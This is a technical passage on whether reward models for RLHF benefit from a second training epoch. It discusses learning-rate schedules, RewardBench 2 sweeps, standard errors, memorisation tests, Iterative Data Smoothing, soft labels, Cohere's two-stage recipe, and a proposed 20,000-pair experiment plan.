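*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) raises the same problem with cosine decay in general model training, and tests a constant rate followed by a "cooldown", in which the rate falls. This scaled about as reliably as cosine decay and lets several runs share their early steps. For a reward model, a team could train at a constant rate, branch off at 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 epochs, and lower the rate to zero over the last fifth of each run. That would produce one-, two- and three-epoch models with 3.6 epochs of computation, instead of the six needed for separate runs. The paper did not test reward models, though, so it would be wise to check one branch against an ordinary annealed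 run.

### The peak rate can reverse the answer

*RewardBench 2* reports benchmark scores for one, two and three epochs at several learning rates:

| Starting model and pairs | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT, Tulu pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
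| Tulu SFT, Skywork pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch hurt at the highest learning rate but helped at the two lower ones, so a team's conclusion about it would depend on which rates it tested. Three epochs never beat two, and the developers dropped three-epoch runs from their later experiments.

At the lowest learning rate, the extra epochs may only have made up for steps that were too small. Three epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ have the same summed step size as one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶, if the schedules have the same shape, and both scored 60.0. The gain from 60.0 to 63.5 at 3 × 10⁻⁶ is better evidence for a second epoch. A single epoch at 6 × 10⁻⁶ would test whether larger steps alone could produce that gain, but the sweep included no rates between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. The gains in the last two rows, 1.1 and 0.3 points,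 could easily be chance, because two pairs of reward models with identical listed settings differed by 0.9 and 1.0 points.

For a fair test, a team should tune the peak learning rate separately for each number of epochs and each schedule, trying the same number of values each time. If the best value is the highest or lowest tried, the team should extend the range before drawing a conclusion.

A team also needs to evaluate the model on prompts that never occur in training. If it splits its data by pair, pairs from the same prompt can land in both the training and test sets, and a model that has memorised the answers will look better than it is. The team should tune on one held-out set and report results on another, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Zhu and colleagues did this, choosing checkpoints by validation loss and plotting the loss on separate test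 data.

### How large a difference means anything?

If a reward model ranks 70% of 1,000 held-out pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of that size, it is about 2 points. A one-point change between epochs therefore means very little.

Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, since only pairs that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If there are 100 such pairs among the 1,000, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1 point. With 4,000 pairs and the same share of such pairs, it falls to 0.5 points. These figures assume that the pairs are independent. When several pairs come from one prompt, the team should estimate the error by resampling whole prompts.

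Adding test pairs does not account for variation between training runs. That requires training each setting with several seeds, which should not be the ones used to choose the learning rate.

### What to measure

Accuracy alone can miss overconfidence, while loss alone can make it look like a loss of ranking ability. Several measurements together distinguish the main outcomes of adding an epoch:

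| Held-out measurement | Useful training | Overconfidence only | Worse rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Falls | Rises | Usually rises |
| Accuracy | Rises | Stays the same | Falls |
| Margins | More pairs have the right sign | All widen in proportion | More pairs have large margins of the wrong sign |
| Pairs to which the model assigns 90% | People agree about 90% of the time | People agree less often | People often agree less often |
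| Loss after rescaling the scores | Falls | Stays the same | Usually rises |

For the last row, the team divides every margin by one constant, chosen on validation data to minimize the loss. In the earlier example of a model with 73% accuracy and a margin of 4 on every pair, rescaling lowers the loss from 1.10 to 0.58. If an extra epoch had also lowered accuracy to 70%, the loss would be 1.22 before rescaling and 0.61 after it. The raw losses are similarly high, but the model has become worse at ranking only in the second case.

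On the first pass, the training loss should be close to the held-out loss if both sets contain the same kind of pairs. A large gap that opens on the second pass is a sign of memorisation. It is a more reliable sign than a drop in training loss alone, which could also come from real learning.

A more direct test is to reverse the labels on 200 of the training pairs. A model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly and has memorised nothing should agree with about 30% of the reversed labels. If it agrees with 60% after the second epoch, it has memorised many of them. The reversed labels slightly harm the model, so this test belongs in a trial run, not the final one.

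Annealing the learning rate to zero flattens the loss curve towards the end of training, whether or not the model has learned all it can. Only a longer run can show whether more training would help.

### Iterative Data Smoothing

If a second epoch does cause memorisation, a team can change the labels before repeating them. Zhu and colleagues' method, Iterative Data Smoothing, starts with ordinary labels, where 1 means that the labeller preferred the chosen answer. After each epoch, the updated model predicts a probability for every pair, and the program moves the label towards that prediction:

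new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The next epoch trains on the new labels. For a label y and margin m, the loss becomes −y · log σ(m) − (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(m)), which has its minimum at a finite margin whenever y is between 0 and 1. In their language-model experiments, Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7. The table follows two pairs through the first update:

| Margin after epoch 1 | Predicted probability | New label | Best margin for the new label | Pull with the old label | Pull with the new label |
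|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.812 | 1.46 | 0.269 | 0.081 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.488 | −0.05 | 0.731 | 0.219 |

In the first row, for example, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.731 = 0.812. On the second pair, the model disagrees with the labeller, and a single update turns the label into almost a tie. This helps if the labeller made a mistake, but the method also softens correct labels on difficult pairs that the model hasn't learned yet, because it cannot distinguish them from mistakes.

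Each label update shrinks the pull on every pair to 30% of its previous size, because subtracting the prediction from both sides of the rule leaves 1 − β times the old difference between label and prediction. The labeller's choice has a weight of 30% in the label after one update, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. If the predictions hardly changed between epochs, the total pull over an endless run would be only 1.43 times that of the first epoch. The method therefore acts partly as a built-in stopping rule, though Adam weakens this effect by rescaling small gradients.

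Zhu and colleagues designed the method for data like their bandit example, in which some pairs are compared many times and others only once. With suitable step sizes, the model learns the frequently compared pairs before their labels change much, while the labels of rarely compared pairs soften before the scores have moved far. Most preference pairs for language models occur only once, so this distinction must come from what different pairs have in common.

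They also prove that if the process runs until nothing changes, all arms end up with equal scores, which would make the reward model useless. However, the proof uses one shared label for all comparisons of the same two arms. When each comparison keeps its own label, as in the algorithm they describe, training can also stop at unequal scores, once every label matches the model's prediction. Either way, the labellers' choices lose influence with each update, so there is little reason to run many epochs.

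### Did the smoothed labels work?

Smoothing kept the test loss falling on the Helpful and Harmless pairs, and larger reward models improved more after the first epoch. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models predict better labels.

They then used each method's best reward model, judged by validation loss, to train a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO. They took the scores of the 6B reward model that had supplied the labels as the true measure of quality. With the hard-label reward model, quality began to decline after a few thousand steps, while with the smoothed one it kept rising. The KL penalty in these runs was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so a KL divergence of 100 lowered the reward by only 0.1. A stronger penalty might have prevented much of the decline.

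On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, the two reward models differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly in quality. Zhu and colleagues report that test accuracy did not drop significantly on this dataset, though it had on the Helpful and Harmless data, so the harm in the main experiment was not only overconfidence.

These are encouraging results, but they come from simulated labels and small reward models, and restoring checkpoints may account for part of the gain.

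A variant that keeps the hard labels but gives doubtful pairs less weight did worse. It multiplies each pair's loss by 2c − 1, or by zero if 2c − 1 is negative, where c is a running measure of the model's confidence in the label. In the table's two cases, the weights would be 0.62 and 0. In theory this variant can recover the true scores with unlimited data, but in preliminary experiments it still overfitted.

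### Soft labels and label smoothing

A team can soften its labels without using the model's predictions. Label smoothing replaces every 1 with a fixed value such as 0.9, which makes the best margin log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. This limits overconfidence but treats obvious and doubtful pairs alike. If several people judged each pair, their votes give better labels. A vote of four to one becomes a label of 0.8, with a best margin of about 1.4.

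How much a soft label helps depends on its value. Cohere used 0.999 for its most trusted pairs and 0.5 for trusted ties. With a label of 0.999, the loss is lowest at a margin of 6.9, and at a margin of 4 the size of its gradient with respect to the margin is still 0.017, compared with 0.018 for a hard label. Labels of 0.999 therefore give almost no protection against memorisation, which may be one reason why Cohere still warns against a second epoch.

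### More pairs instead of more passes

Cohere avoided repetition by adding data of lower quality. It divided reward-model training into two stages:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | About 4 million of lower quality | About 350,000 of high quality |
| Labels | An ensemble of reward models | Strength of human preference, model ensembles, or the fixed values above |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
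| Highest learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

When an ensemble's label contradicted the human annotation, Cohere moved the sample to the first stage. The model thus learns the general task from plentiful, doubtful data and then adjusts to the best data at less than a tenth of the peak rate. The second stage is not necessarily short. If its batches hold 16 pairs each, one pass takes about 21,900 steps, compared with 3,900 for the first stage. (Cohere packs several pairs into one training sample, so the real number may be lower.)

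The finished reward model scored 92.7% on the original RewardBench. Cohere reports no one-stage model for comparison, so this shows only that the recipe can produce a good reward model. Machine-labelled pairs are still an attractive alternative to a second epoch for a team with few human labels and spare computing power, because they contain new answers, although they also pass on the mistakes of the models that labelled them.

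### Early stopping, averaging and generative reward models

Early stopping means ending a run once held-out results stop improving. It takes little extra effort and sometimes shows that even one epoch is too long, as in the Bradley-Terry run by Wang and colleagues, where the best checkpoint came about halfway through. But a checkpoint from the middle of a decaying schedule misses the small updates at the end of training. A team can use the first run only to find a good length, then train again with a schedule that reaches zero at that point.

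Combining checkpoints is another way to reduce noise. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) trained reward models for diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. It compared using a single checkpoint with averaging several, voting across several, and a bootstrap method. These alternatives generally selected better outputs than the single checkpoint. The benefit may not carry over to text. When Cohere merged copies of its multilingual language model trained with different seeds, the result improved slightly after supervised fine-tuning but not after preference tuning.

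Generative reward models might be harmed less by repeated labels, because they write new reasoning each time they see an example. Wang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, so only the prompt and the yes-or-no label repeated. But their best checkpoint came during the first of three epochs, so the run doesn't show that repeats help. Compared with the corresponding scalar model, the generative model took 512 node-hours to train instead of 24, and it takes more than 100 times as long to score an answer.

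### A plan for 20,000 pairs

Suppose a team trains on 20,000 pairs and holds out another 6,000 with different prompts, using 2,000 for tuning and 4,000 for the final test. At a batch size of 64, one epoch takes about 313 steps.

The baseline is one epoch with linear decay to zero, which is close to current practice. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies whether narrow training can misalign a reward model more broadly. Its reward models train for one epoch on a linear schedule, even though the main comparison uses only 1,000 pairs, or 63 steps at a batch size of 16.

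The team first makes 12 tuning runs, with one seed each:

| Run | Steps | Schedule | Peak rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch, annealed | 313 | Linear to zero | 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two epochs, annealed | 626 | Linear to zero over both epochs | 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One epoch, constant | 313 | Constant | 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each learning rate in the table is double the one before, so the table includes the control that the *RewardBench 2* sweep lacked. One annealed epoch at 6 × 10⁻⁶ has the same summed step size as two annealed epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶ or one constant-rate epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶. If all three do equally well, performance depends on the summed step size rather than on repetition or the schedule.

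The team then trains five new seeds for each of the three settings, using that setting's best learning rate. The tuning runs take 16 epochs and the new seeds take 20. If the 64 GPU-hours reported in *RewardBench 2* are for its 270,000-pair dataset, all 36 epochs would take about 170 GPU-hours for an 8B model, less than a quarter of the time for one of that paper's PPO runs.

If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as the InstructGPT results suggested, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.5 points from the seeds and up to another 0.5 from the 4,000 test pairs, or up to about 0.7 combined. A second epoch is worth adopting if it raises average accuracy by at least 1.5 points, about twice that error, without raising the rescaled loss. If the gain is smaller, one can either test with more seeds and pairs or keep the one-epoch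 model, which takes less compute to train.

If accuracy falls in the second epoch and the training loss shows memorisation, the team can repeat the two-epoch runs with smoothed labels and apply the same threshold. If the second epoch passes, the last step is to divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on the same set of answers, then train a policy with each model. Both policies should use the same KL penalty, and people should compare the policies' answers at similar lengths.
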